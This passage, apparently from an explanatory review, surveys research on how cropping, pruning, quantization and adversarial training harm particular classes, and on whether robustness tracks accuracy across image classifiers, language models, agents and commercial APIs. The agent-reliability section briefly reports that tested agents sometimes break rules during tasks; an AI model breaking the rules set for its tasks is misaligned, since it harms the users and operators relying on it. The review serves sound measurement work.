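Many of the losses also came from how the photographs were labelled. ImageNet gives each photograph one label, even if it shows several objects or if two labels mean almost the same thing. Other researchers had since reassessed the test photographs, using models to propose additional labels and human annotators to decide which were acceptable. When Kirichenko and colleagues accepted any of these labels as correct, the number of classes with a drop of more than 4 points fell from 83 to 37, and no class dropped by more than 11 points. The 50 classes that had lost about 5 points on average now lost about 1. Accuracy on barn spiders had fallen from 63% to 47% under the original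 labels, but under the reassessed labels it was highest with the strongest cropping.

To explain the remaining drops, the researchers checked which wrong answers had replaced the right ones. They left out animals, whose labels are less reliable. Among the most affected classes, about 53% of the confusions were between similar objects, such as a frying pan and a wok. Another 21% involved objects that often appear together. For example, a training crop of a graduate may show only the mortarboard but keep the label "academic gown", so the model tends to answer "academic gown" for a mortarboard on its own. About 16% were between practically identical classes, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses", and hardly count as mistakes. The remaining 10% are the most worrying because the model confused unrelated things, such as bath towels and pillows.

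Rarity had some effect even though ImageNet is nearly balanced. The dataset has 104 classes with fewer training photographs than the rest, and 21% of those were among the most affected. If cropping makes two classes look more alike, the model may tend to predict the one with more training photographs.

Balestriero and colleagues tried not cropping the photographs of the classes that suffer, but this made matters worse. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that if the model calls wheels cars because it has trained on cropped cars, the cropping has to change for cars rather than wheels. They therefore looked for the classes that the model wrongly predicted more often under strong cropping. For each of the 50 classes where these errors had increased most, they chose the crop size that minimised the total of two kinds of mistake: assigning other images to the class and failing to recognise images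 that belong to it. They then retrained the model.

| Cropping in training | All classes | 50 most harmed classes | Other 950 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild for all | 74.65% | 59.11% | 75.47% |
| Strong for all | 76.79% | 53.93% | 77.99% |
| Strong, but none for the harmed classes | 76.11% | 43.02% | 77.85% |
| Strong, but adjusted for 50 classes that attract wrong answers | 76.68% | 56.34% | 77.75% |

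The repair recovered nearly half of the loss and lowered average accuracy by a tenth of a percentage point. A similar repair of a vision transformer, which adjusted cropping for only ten classes, raised accuracy on its most harmed classes from 52.3% to 55.5%. The gain may be smaller on new photographs, because the researchers appear to have chosen the crop sizes based on mistakes on the same photographs they used to measure the result.

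### Compression, where the average barely moves

Pruning compresses a model by setting some of its weights (the numbers it learned in training) to zero. The share of weights that are zero is called the sparsity. Quantization keeps all the weights but stores them less precisely.

Research on how pruning affects individual classes goes back to *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* by Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019). In experiments that included ImageNet, they trained 30 models at each level of pruning and compared them with 30 unpruned ones. For each class, they tested whether the change in accuracy differed from the average change.

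| Compression | Average accuracy | Classes that changed differently from the average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.68% | – |
| 30% of weights pruned | 76.46% | 68 |
| 50% pruned | 75.87% | 170 |
| 70% pruned | 75.02% | 372 |
| 90% pruned | 72.60% | 637 |
| Quantized to 16 bits | 76.65% | 58 |
| Quantized to 8 bits (fixed-point) | 76.46% | 119 |

The last column includes classes that improved or fell by less than the average, as well as those that fell by more. The researchers ran 1,000 tests at a significance level of 5%, so about 50 classes should appear in it by chance. The 58 and the 68 are therefore weak evidence of any effect, but the 372 and the 637 are far beyond chance. Among the classes in this column, the average loss was much larger than the average gain, which means that the damage from pruning was concentrated in relatively few classes.

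Hooker and colleagues also looked for individual photographs on which the pruned models' most common answer differed from the unpruned models'. At 90% sparsity, these made up 10% of the test set. They were already difficult, since unpruned models classified only 40% of a sample of them correctly. When 85 people examined 1,230 photographs, they judged the official label wrong or inadequate for 20% of the affected photographs and 9% of the others. They said that 44% of the affected photographs required a fine distinction, compared with 9% of the others. As with cropping, part of the apparent damage is therefore a problem with the labels. But pruning also made models less robust to blur, noise and fog, and this effect grew with the level of pruning.

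Tran, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Pruning has a disparate impact on model accuracy*, worked out why small groups should be especially vulnerable. Pruning moves a model from its trained weights to different ones, some of them zero. Let d be the distance between the two sets of weights. For a group a of inputs, the rise in loss is at most

‖gₐ‖ × d + ½ × λ(Hₐ) × d² + terms of order d³.

Here gₐ is the gradient of the group's loss, and its size, ‖gₐ‖, measures how steeply that loss changes as the weights change. Hₐ is the Hessian, the table of the loss's second derivatives, which describe how quickly the slope itself changes. Its largest eigenvalue, λ(Hₐ), is the greatest curvature in any direction.

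Training typically stops near a point where the gradient of the average loss is zero. Each group's own gradient can still be nonzero there, as long as the gradients cancel when weighted by the groups' shares of the data. If common examples make up 90% of the data and rare ones 10%, the rare group's gradient must be nine times as large as the common group's. The Hessian, which measures the curvature of the loss, tends to be large for groups that the model often gets wrong or is unsure about. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the weights change by a distance d of 0.1. The common group has a gradient of 0.1 and a curvature of 10, and the rare group has 0.9 and 40. Ignoring the smallest terms, the loss can rise by up to 0.06 for the common group and up to 0.29 for the rare one.

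These are upper bounds, not predictions, and under heavy pruning d is so large that the omitted terms matter. Tran and colleagues therefore also pruned a classifier that sorts photographs of faces into ethnic groups. As they removed more weights, accuracy on the largest group (42% of the photographs) held steady and eventually rose, while accuracy on the smallest (7%) fell sharply. But the smallest group was labelled "Others", and such a mixed category would be hard to learn however many photographs it contained.

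Medical images offer a better test of whether rarity matters, because the datasets contain many classes of very different sizes. In *How Does Pruning Impact Long-Tailed Multi-Label Medical Image Classifiers?*, Holste, Jiang and colleagues (2023) trained classifiers on two large collections of chest X-rays, again with 30 runs, and removed the smallest weights. They measured average precision, which is a model's precision averaged over all levels of recall as its threshold is lowered to catch more of the true cases. The mean over all diseases did not fall significantly until 65% of the weights had been removed from classifiers trained on one collection and 60% from those trained on the other. Rarer diseases generally needed less pruning than common ones to lose a fifth of their average precision. The rank correlation between how common a disease was and how much pruning caused that loss was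 0.61 in one collection and 0.93 in the other, where 1 would mean that the two rankings matched exactly.

This result might have been specific to one pruning method. In *Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability* (September 2026), Khalid, Saleem and colleagues tested four methods on two neural-network designs, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121. They used one of the same X-ray collections, in which the most common label has 507 times as many training images as the rarest, and a collection of skin-lesion images, where the ratio is 54. They pruned in steps of 5% up to a sparsity of 95% and repeated everything three times.

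Two of the methods, SNIP and GraSP, use gradients to choose which weights to keep, and the researchers trained the models on the medical images after pruning. Of the other two, one removes the smallest weights from a trained model and the other removes random weights, with no further training. Under all four, rarer classes generally deteriorated earlier and further, though there were exceptions. SNIP did the least damage overall and even improved a few classes at low to moderate sparsity. Removing the smallest weights was harmless at first, but performance collapsed at high sparsity. We can't tell how much of SNIP's advantage comes from its choice of weights and how much from the training that followed.

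Khalid and colleagues suggest that a model represents common diseases redundantly, so it can lose some weights and still recognise them, but may rely on only a few weights to recognise a rare one. They didn't test this directly. Their measure, the relative loss in average precision, somewhat exaggerates the contrast. A model that ranks images at random has an average precision roughly equal to the class's share of the images. In their X-ray test set, that share is 38% for "No Finding" and 0.3% for a calcified aorta, so the relative loss can be far greater for the rare class even if the model has become useless for both.

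### Adversarial training, where average robustness rises

Throughout adversarial training, a program alters each training image within a fixed limit to mislead the current model as much as possible, then adjusts the model to give the right answer for the altered image. The resulting model withstands many attacks but is usually less accurate on unaltered images.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *To be Robust or to be Fair*, showed how much the losses and gains from adversarial training can differ between classes. They used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten equal classes, and allowed the attacker to change each colour value by at most 8 on a scale of 255. The table gives a model's accuracy on the two hardest and two easiest classes after ordinary training and after adversarial training.

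| Class | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 88.7% → 65.2% | 0% → 17.3% |
| Dog | 90.0% → 73.1% | 0% → 33.6% |
| Ship | 96.5% → 93.6% | 0% → 59.2% |
| Car | 98.2% → 93.9% | 0% → 65.7% |

Every class started at zero accuracy under attack, so none could decline, but a wide gap opened between cats and cars. Without attack, all four classes lost accuracy, and cats lost more than five times as much as cars. A team that reported only the average accuracy under attack, about 44%, would have missed both the gap and the losses.

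Unequal amounts of data can't be the reason here. Xu and colleagues proved, for a simplified case with two equally common classes, that unequal difficulty is enough to make one class lose accuracy when a model is trained to resist attacks. Suppose the examples of one class are more spread out than those of the other. An attacker can push every example towards the opposite class, so the model has to be trained as if the classes were closer together and overlapped more. To minimize overall error, the model then has to move the boundary further into the spread-out class, which lowers that class's accuracy even when nobody attacks.

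*Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (Benz, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) also supports this emphasis on the data. Different network designs did poorly on much the same classes, and changing the details of the training procedure made little difference. Gaps between classes already existed after ordinary training, and adversarial training usually widened them. The researchers suspect that a class is weak when another one resembles it, as dogs resemble cats.

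Later work found the same pattern in many more models. *GF-Score* (Shah, Visavadiya and Padala, 2026) estimated how much alteration each class can withstand in 17 CIFAR-10 models that various groups had trained to resist attack. "Cat" was the weakest class in 76% of them, and models that were more robust overall tended to have wider gaps between classes. The study compared finished models, so it doesn't show what caused the gaps, but it makes it unlikely that the weakness of "cat" was specific to one experiment.

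Unequal class sizes make the problem much worse. In *Adversarial Robustness under Long-Tailed Distribution*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2021) made a version of CIFAR-10 in which the largest class had 50 times as many training photographs as the smallest. Adversarial training then reduced accuracy on unaltered photographs more for the rare classes than for the common ones. To check whether a shortage of data explained this, the researchers also trained on a balanced set with the same total number of photographs as the unbalanced one. All classes did somewhat worse with this smaller balanced set than with the full, balanced dataset. With the unbalanced set, the common classes became more robust than with the full dataset while the rare ones fell behind, so the imbalance had an effect beyond that of having less data.

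Cho, Lee and Kim (2025), in *Long-tailed Adversarial Training with Self-Distillation*, proved that adversarial training can make a rare class less robust than ordinary training does. In their simplified case, there are two classes, and the common one is r times as large as the rare one. Each input has n features, which vary around η for one class and −η for the other with a standard deviation of 1, and the attacker can shift every feature by ε, which is smaller than η. For the best possible classifiers of each kind, the rare class's error under attack is

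- after ordinary training: Φ(−√n(η − ε) + ln r / (2√n η))
- after adversarial training: Φ(−√n(η − ε) + ln r / (2√n (η − ε)))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The expressions differ only in the last denominator, which is smaller after adversarial training, so the error is larger whenever r is greater than 1. With n = 2, η = 1, ε = 0.5 and r = 5, adversarial training raises average accuracy under attack from 84.2% to 86.2%. Accuracy on the common class rises from 89.9% to 96.7%, and accuracy on the rare class falls from 55.5% to 33.3%.

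Cho and colleagues found the same reversal in real photographs, using an unbalanced version of CIFAR-10. Under a weak attack, which could change colour values by at most 2 instead of the usual 8, adversarial training made the model more robust overall but less robust on the rare classes. At the usual strength, a model with ordinary training already fails on practically every image, so adversarial training cannot make the rare classes less robust.

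They also compared several kinds of adversarial training at the usual strength. PGD is a common attack that alters an image in many small steps, and AutoAttack is a stronger combination of attacks. Wu and colleagues developed RoBal to compensate for class sizes.

| Method | Average under PGD | Average under AutoAttack | Tail class under PGD | Tail class without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 29.3% | 27.6% | 1.0% | 12.7% |
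| AWP, a refinement of it | 32.4% | 30.4% | 0.2% | 5.3% |
| RoBal | 35.3% | 28.8% | 33.1% | 70.4% |
| Cho and colleagues' method | 38.9% | 34.3% | 36.9% | 73.8% |

Replacing standard adversarial training with AWP raised average robustness by three points but lowered accuracy on unattacked tail-class inputs from 12.7% to 5.3%. This trade-off is avoidable, since the tail class and the average both improved in the last row. The tail figures under PGD may be too optimistic. Wu and colleagues found that some ways of compensating for class size make PGD less effective without making the model more robust, and RoBal's average drops noticeably under AutoAttack.

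A rare class with almost no robustness is more dangerous than its share of the data suggests. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Taming the Long Tail* that an attacker can deliberately target rare classes. They propose training with stronger attacks on rare classes and weaker attacks on common ones.

### From an experiment to an update

These experiments show that cropping, pruning and adversarial training can each make a model worse on particular classes, but they do not show how often companies' updates do so. Strong cropping is already the default in common training recipes, so the next version of a product will probably use it just as the last one did. Few developers would prune a diagnostic model to 95% sparsity, and Khalid and colleagues recommend moderate levels. Real updates also tend to combine several changes, and new training data for a rare class could outweigh the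 harm from compression. Nearly all of these models are image classifiers with a fixed list of labels, so the effects may differ in size for a language model.

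## Comparisons of many models: does robustness follow accuracy?

Researchers who compare many finished models disagree on whether more accurate models are generally more robust. Some have found the two so closely connected that a team could almost rely on improving accuracy alone. Others have found that the connection is weak or even reversed for some regions, patients and kinds of task.

### Accuracy on the line

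In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from old methods such as nearest neighbours and random forests to convolutional networks and vision transformers. They tested each model on in-distribution and out-of-distribution images and plotted its two accuracies as one point.

They rescaled both axes with the probit transform. This replaces each accuracy with the point on a standard normal curve that has that share of the area to its left, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 98% becomes about 2. On this scale, the step from 84% to 98% is as large as the step from 50% to 84%. The points then lay close to a straight line in most comparisons. The table gives some of the results. R² is the share of the variation in out-of-distribution accuracy that the line accounts for.

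| Training data | Out-of-distribution test | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | A remake of its test set | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | A remake of its test set | 219 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | Its test photographs with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018 | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras (models first trained on ImageNet) | Cameras in other places | 66 | 0.881 |
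| Wildlife cameras (models trained from scratch) | Cameras in other places | 63 | 0.536 |

The satellite result is the most relevant to a deployed model. The test images were several years newer than the training images, and each model was scored on its accuracy in the world region where it did worst. Models that were more accurate on familiar images were also more accurate on this test.

Training for longer, changing the model's size or using anything from 1% to 80% of the CIFAR-10 training photographs moved models along the line but not off it. A team that improves its model in one of these ways can therefore expect it to improve on shifted inputs too, if those inputs follow the pattern.

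Even if models follow the line, the gap between familiar and shifted inputs may not close. On a line that passes through 50% on both axes and has a slope of 0.7 on the probit scale, a model with 84.1% accuracy on familiar inputs gets 75.8% on shifted ones, and a model with 97.7% gets 91.9%. The gap shrinks from 8.3 points to 5.8, but the ratio of the error rate on shifted inputs to that on familiar ones rises from about 1.5 to 3.5.

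Some changes in the inputs broke the pattern. Among models that recognised breast cancer with 95% accuracy in tissue images from the hospitals they had trained on, accuracy at a new hospital ranged from about 50%, equivalent to guessing, to 95%. For CIFAR-10 photographs with random noise, R² was only 0.44, but it rose to 0.93 when the noise varied between pixels as real photographs do. The pattern also broke down for the wildlife photographs when the researchers divided the data differently.

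Miller and colleagues worked out why a line might appear at all in a simplified case with two equally common classes. The examples of each class form a round cloud in d dimensions with standard deviation σ. The shift multiplies the distance between the clouds by α and their spread by γ, and then pushes their centres a distance β in opposite directions along a randomly chosen line. For a classifier that separates the clouds with a flat boundary,

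probit(new accuracy) = (α/γ) × probit(old accuracy) + (β/(γσ)) × cos φ,

where φ is the angle between the classifier's weights and the direction of the push. The slope α/γ is the same for every classifier, so only the last term can move one off the line. In many dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any fixed one. With 100,000 dimensions, cos φ is typically about 0.003, so the last term almost vanishes.

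This argument depends on the shift being unrelated to the models. If somebody who knows the models picks the direction, cos φ can be large, and the relation between the two accuracies can become highly non-linear. Liang, Mao and colleagues reported in 2022 that performance on different natural subpopulations of the same data can also be correlated non-linearly. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) compared a more varied selection of models and found an inverse correlation in a few real datasets. Wrong labels are one possible reason, as Sanyal and colleagues proved for linear classifiers.

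### Rephrased questions and cleaned tests

A common way to test a language model's robustness is to ask it the same question in different ways. Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, argued that models pass this test without special effort once they are good at the task. They gave nine models 100 questions from each of six datasets, with tasks ranging from judging whether a film review was positive to answering graduate-level science questions. They asked each question 24 times, once for every combination of two wordings, two numbers of worked examples, three levels of irrelevant noise in the text and two settings for the randomness of the answer. A model counted as robust on a question only if all 24 answers agreed.

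Task performance accounted for 92.4% of the variation in robustness across the models and datasets. High scores alone do not explain this. A model with an independent 97% chance of being right each time would be right on all 24 forms of a question only 48% of the time. On the film reviews, the models scored 95% to 97% and answered consistently on 81% to 94% of the questions. Their mistakes must have been concentrated on a few difficult reviews, so rephrasing an easy one was unlikely to change the answer.

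Much of that 92.4% probably reflects differences between datasets, since every model did better on film reviews than on graduate science. Accuracy is less informative for a team choosing between two models for one task. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b scored within about a point of each other, but the larger model was consistent on 78% of the questions and the smaller one on 56%.

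A model can also be consistently wrong. To check their result, Ashury-Tahan and colleagues used an earlier benchmark of questions about tables, which measured robustness by how little a model's score on a question varied. On its financial questions, Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest score of 14 models, 4%, and the highest robustness, 63%. The correlation between score and robustness on these questions works out at about −0.1 across all 14 models, and about 0.6 without Llama 3.1 8B.

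The researchers suggest that robustness may deserve less attention because it is likely to improve along with performance. That is reasonable for harmless rewordings of questions that a model almost always gets right. They did not test deliberate attacks, closed models or tasks in which the model uses tools.

It is hard to establish that a model is almost always right when the test itself contains mistakes. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) cleaned samples from 15 older tests. They had several language models answer every question, inspected each question that at least one model got wrong, and corrected the official answer or removed the question where necessary. In SVAMP, a set of school arithmetic problems, faults in the test had caused 77% of the models' apparent errors, and cleaning the sample reduced the average number of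 errors from 18.8 to 4.3.

On the cleaned tests, more capable models were generally more reliable, which the researchers defined as making fewer mistakes on easy questions. GPT-4o had an average error rate of 2.4%, and the smaller GPT-4o mini had 6.9%. Among Meta's Llama 3.1 models, the rates were 1.9% for the largest and 4.0% for the next largest. All 24 models date from early 2025 or before, so these particular errors may be gone by now.

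The ranking by average error hid some large exceptions. OpenAI's o3-mini, at its high setting, made at most two mistakes on each of the six mathematics tests. But it made 35 mistakes on one 164-question reading test, more than any other model, including Mistral Small, whose average error rate was over three times as high.

Vendrow and colleagues also found a fault in an otherwise strong model, the June version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When a problem asked how many buses a school needed and the division came out exactly, the model sometimes rounded up anyway and gave one bus too many. When the correct answer was a prime number, it did this about 20% of the time. Developers are unlikely to track division problems with prime answers as a separate slice.

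### The gap between Europe and Africa

Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues (2023), in *Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?*, tested whether progress on ImageNet had improved object recognition for people in different parts of the world. They ran 98 image classifiers on two collections of photographs of household objects. DollarStreet has 38,000 photographs from 54 countries in four regions, and GeoDE has 61,000 from six regions. The models ranged from ResNets, an established type of convolutional network, to the largest versions of CLIP, trained on two billion images paired with text.

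For every point of accuracy that models gained on ImageNet, they gained about half a point on DollarStreet, a set of photos from real homes. They gained about 1.4 points on three standard tests of robustness, which use sketches, artistic renditions and objects in unusual positions. DollarStreet accuracy therefore improved much less than those tests would suggest. On average it still followed ImageNet accuracy, with a straight line accounting for 93% of the variation.

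This progress was uneven across regions. All the models did best on photographs from Europe and worst on those from Africa, and the gap was more than three times as large for the best models as for the weakest. Accuracy rose in every region, but almost twice as fast in Europe as in Africa.

The "more than tripled" figure also depends heavily on the starting point. A very weak model has a small gap because it does poorly everywhere. The largest gaps in the study were about 20 points, so the weakest models must have had gaps of less than 7. The best CLIP model's gap was 17.0 points, only about a sixth larger than the ResNets' average of 14.5.

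On GeoDE, the gap was 5.0 points for the ResNets and 6.5 for the best CLIP model, and the regions improved at much more similar rates than on DollarStreet. Progress on the standard tests did not predict a smaller gap, but the gap did not grow dramatically as it had on DollarStreet. Both collections have consistent image quality and roughly equal numbers of photographs per region, so bad photographs are unlikely to explain the gaps. Richards and colleagues suspect the training data. In an early experiment, they retrained only the last layer of a model on more representative images and reduced the gap on both collections by more than two thirds.

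### Searching for inputs where better models do worse

Richards and colleagues could compare regions because somebody had recorded where each photograph came from. Many groups have no such label. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, built a procedure called OODSelect that searches for groups on which models with higher in-distribution accuracy do worse, without knowing in advance what the inputs in a group have in common. It works as follows:

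1. Train hundreds or thousands of different models on the same in-distribution data, and reserve some of them for the final test.
2. Measure each model's accuracy on held-out in-distribution inputs and convert it to the probit scale.
3. Run every model on every out-of-distribution input, recording 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.
4. Choose S, the number of inputs the subset should contain.
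5. Give every out-of-distribution input a weight between 0 and 1, and adjust the weights by gradient descent to minimise

   correlation(in-distribution accuracy, accuracy on the weighted inputs) + λ × (S − sum of the weights)².

6. Take the selected inputs and calculate the correlation again for the reserved models.

An image that only the weaker models get right lowers the correlation, so the search tends to give it a high weight. The λ term penalises subsets whose size differs from S.

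Salaudeen and colleagues counted a correlation below −0.3 as a reversal. The table shows the largest subset of each dataset that met this standard.

| Out-of-distribution data | Inputs | Largest reversed subset | Share of inputs | Models trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% | 1,800 |
| Online comments | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% | 710 |
| Tissue slides, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% | 944 |
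| Everyday photographs (VLCS) | 2,656 | 800 | 30% | 4,200 |
| Tissue slides, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% | 944 |
| Wildlife cameras | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% | 2,980 |
| Sketches of objects (PACS) | 3,929 | 250 | 6% | 2,804 |

The chest X-ray models classified images by whether they showed any abnormality. They were trained on four collections and tested on a fifth. The correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy was 0.86 across all 71,433 images, but −0.60 across the 55,000 selected images.

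Better models can do worse on three quarters of the images and still do better overall if their gains on the rest are large enough. Suppose that a better model loses 1 point of accuracy on 77% of the images and gains 10 points on the other 23%. Its overall accuracy changes by −0.77 + 2.30, a gain of about 1.5 points. Overall accuracy can therefore hide small losses for most patients. A correlation measures how regularly two quantities move together, not how far they move, so the correlation of −0.60 does not show whether the losses were large enough to matter to a doctor.

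Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, put the finding more strongly in MIT EECS's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, saying that the best model on average could be the worst for 6% to 75% of the new data. This could happen, but the correlations don't show that it usually does. Even with a correlation of −0.60, in-distribution accuracy accounts for only 36% of the variation between models on the selected images, and with −0.3 it accounts for 9%. Salaudeen and colleagues wrote in the preprint that accuracy on the line is "often" an artifact of lumping different inputs together, but in the conference proceedings abstract they wrote only that it "can be" one.

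### Did the search create the effect?

A search through 70,000 images for those on which good models fail will find some, but the models may have failed on them only by chance. The most important check against this is the reserved models, which played no part in the selection. The negative correlation persisted when the researchers tested them. It would have vanished if the search had found only chance failures by the earlier models.

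The reserved models might still have resembled the others, since a small ResNet and a large one tend to make similar mistakes. Salaudeen and colleagues therefore repeated the test with each model family, such as ResNets, used in either the selection or the final test but not both. For the chest X-rays, the negative correlation weakened but remained. The results were similar when the researchers used the models' ranks instead of their accuracies, so a few unusual models did not cause the correlation.

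The researchers also tried simpler ways of choosing the inputs. Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation of the full data, so a smaller sample alone did not reverse it. Subsets of the inputs that models most often got wrong had correlations near zero, which suggests that OODSelect was not merely collecting difficult cases. When they ran the search separately for different subset sizes, it chose many of the same inputs each time.

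These checks make it hard to dismiss the effect as a statistical accident, but they don't show whether it could help predict which future patients are at risk. The researchers held back models but describe no similar test with held-back images. A hospital would want to know whether a group found among last year's patients could be recognised among this year's, and whether the better models would again do worse on that group.

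Labels could also cause problems. If an official label is wrong, a better model is more likely to disagree with it and have a correct answer marked wrong. The near-zero correlation on the most-missed inputs is evidence against ordinary labelling mistakes as the whole explanation. But if one hospital calls a borderline image normal and the others call it abnormal, a model that has learned the other hospitals' habits well would do worse at that hospital, and these checks could not distinguish this from a medical failure.

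To identify the affected patients, the researchers compared the selected X-rays with the full set. They concluded that models with better overall performance did worse on patients with pleural conditions, which affect the lining around the lungs, and on those with an enlarged central chest cavity. Pleural conditions appeared in 68% of the selected subset and 61% of the full set. This comparison is weaker evidence than measuring accuracy on every patient with such a condition. The figures are also puzzling, because 39% of the subset had the label "No Finding", and 68% and 39% add up to more than 100%.

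Models trained on general images and text, without specific training on these datasets, instead showed positive correlations on the selected subsets of the five image datasets, from 0.62 for the everyday photographs to 1.00 for the tissue slides. Salaudeen and colleagues warn against concluding that such models are robust. If a model never trained on images from the first hospital, images from both hospitals are equally new to it. Alternatively, its training data may have included images from both, because many of the datasets are public.

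### Agents that succeed only some of the time

An agent is a language model that carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as a web browser or a database. Its users may care less about its average success than about whether it will do the same thing tomorrow. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) proposed twelve measures of reliability, in four groups.

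| Group | What the measures capture |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use the same kinds of action, take them in the same order and cost about the same |
| Robustness | How much accuracy remains when tools fail, when data formats change and when somebody rephrases the instructions |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate, whether it is more confident on tasks it solves, and a score that combines the two |
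| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the violations are |

To measure consistency of outcome, the researchers run each task several times, calculate (2p − 1)², where p is the share of successful runs, and average the result over all tasks. A task that the agent always solves or always fails scores 1, and one that it solves in half of the runs scores 0. Two agents that both succeed 60% of the time can therefore score very differently. An agent that always solves the same 60% of tasks scores 1, while one with a 60% chance on every task scores close to 0. Only the first agent's users can learn which jobs to give it.

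Each robustness measure is the accuracy under the altered conditions divided by the normal accuracy, capped at 1. The overall reliability score averages the scores for consistency, robustness and predictability. The researchers report safety separately because one disastrous action in a hundred would hardly change an average.

The version published at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026 covers 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They range from older models such as GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku to newer ones such as GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The agents attempted 165 general research tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. The researchers left out the other 24 airline tasks because an earlier review had found errors in them. They ran every task five times, wrote five paraphrases of each and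 made tools fail with a probability of 20%.

Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose substantially, but overall reliability improved only a little. The reliability gains were moderate on the airline tasks and barely visible on GAIA. Newer models broke fewer rules, and their confidence matched their success rate better. Consistency hardly improved, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. On GAIA, some of the most recent models were worse than earlier ones at distinguishing their successes from their failures.

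That last result is an absolute decline, but in a measure of self-knowledge, not in the number of tasks solved. Most of the other results show reliability not keeping up with accuracy, and the way reliability is measured may make these results look worse than they are for users. If rephrasing lowers an old agent's accuracy from 50% to 40% and a new agent's from 90% to 72%, both get a robustness score of 0.8, although the new agent solves nearly twice as many rephrased tasks.

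Consistency can fall because an agent has improved. An agent that always fails a task gets a perfect consistency score of 1 for that task. If an update lets it solve the task half the time, the score drops to 0, even though no user is worse off. The overall score also has limited room to rise, because most models were already close to the maximum on two of the three robustness measures.

Rabanser and colleagues accept that sufficient capability would make an agent reliable, but only if the agent never failed. Such an agent would be perfectly consistent and could safely be confident about everything. Current agents are far from that on realistic tasks, and researchers keep designing harder ones. The study covers only two benchmarks, with one set of supporting software for each, so a product built differently around the same model might be more or less reliable.

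### How far the studies disagree

All these researchers compare better models with worse ones, but they measure different things, and each measure has its own blind spot.

| Study | What it measures | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Miller and colleagues | Accuracy on a whole shifted test set or its worst region | A small group that gets worse |
| Ashury-Tahan and colleagues | Agreement between answers to 24 forms of a question | Answers that are always wrong |
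| Vendrow and colleagues | Errors on easy questions with checked answers | Kinds of question that the tests don't include |
| Richards and colleagues | The difference in accuracy between regions | Whether the weaker region improved, unless they also report its accuracy |
| Salaudeen and colleagues | The direction of the trend on selected inputs | How much accuracy was lost |
| Rabanser and colleagues | Stability over repeated runs and altered conditions | How many tasks the agent solves |

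Several of the results that seem to conflict come from the same models. The X-ray classifiers that got worse on 55,000 images as they improved elsewhere still followed Miller and colleagues' pattern closely on the full set. The classifiers with the growing gap between Europe and Africa also followed a line on DollarStreet as a whole. A team's next model will therefore probably have higher average accuracy on shifted inputs, but the team still has good reason to check each region or group of patients.

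The disagreement about rephrasing is more direct. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues found that robustness closely follows performance, while Rabanser and colleagues found that sensitivity to rephrasing varied substantially between models and that the newest ones were only modestly better. Task length may explain the difference. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues' own experiments asked for a single short answer, but an agent takes many steps, and a change in any of them can alter the result. If rephrasing has a 1% chance of changing each step, it has about an 18% chance of changing at least one step of a twenty-step task. Neither team ran the other's tasks, so this explanation remains a guess.

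## Deployed classifiers and language models followed across updates

Comparing unrelated models can show whether better models tend to be more robust, but users of a particular product need to know how its next update will affect them. Researchers can measure an update's effects by sending the product the same inputs on different dates. Users may get no warning of an update, since a company can replace the model behind a product without changing the product's name.

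### Commercial classifiers from 2020 to 2022

An API (application programming interface) lets a customer's program send inputs to a company's model and receive the answers. For *HAPI*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2022) sent 21 public datasets to APIs from Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM and several other companies on two or three dates between 2020 and 2022. The tasks included recognising spoken commands, judging whether a review was positive and naming the objects in a photograph. The researchers collected 1,761,417 data points and found that performance changed in more than 60% of the 63 combinations of API and dataset.

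Performance improved in some cases and declined in others, even within one product. Google's image API lost 1% on one set of photographs and gained 3.7% on another. IBM's entity recogniser, which marks the names of people, places and organisations in a text, fell from 50% to 45% on a collection of English texts between March and August 2022. Everypixel's image tagger fell from 47% to 27% on a large set of photographs between late 2020 and early 2022. Its confidence rose over the same period, and the researchers suspect the company had removed low-confidence labels, including many correct ones.

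Small changes in accuracy often hid many flips. Amazon's sentiment API changed about 10% of its answers on a set of 25,000 film reviews, while its accuracy moved by about one point. Each review in this test is either positive or negative, so every changed answer went from right to wrong (a negative flip) or from wrong to right (a positive flip). If accuracy fell by one point, about 5.5% of the answers were negative flips and 4.5% were positive flips.

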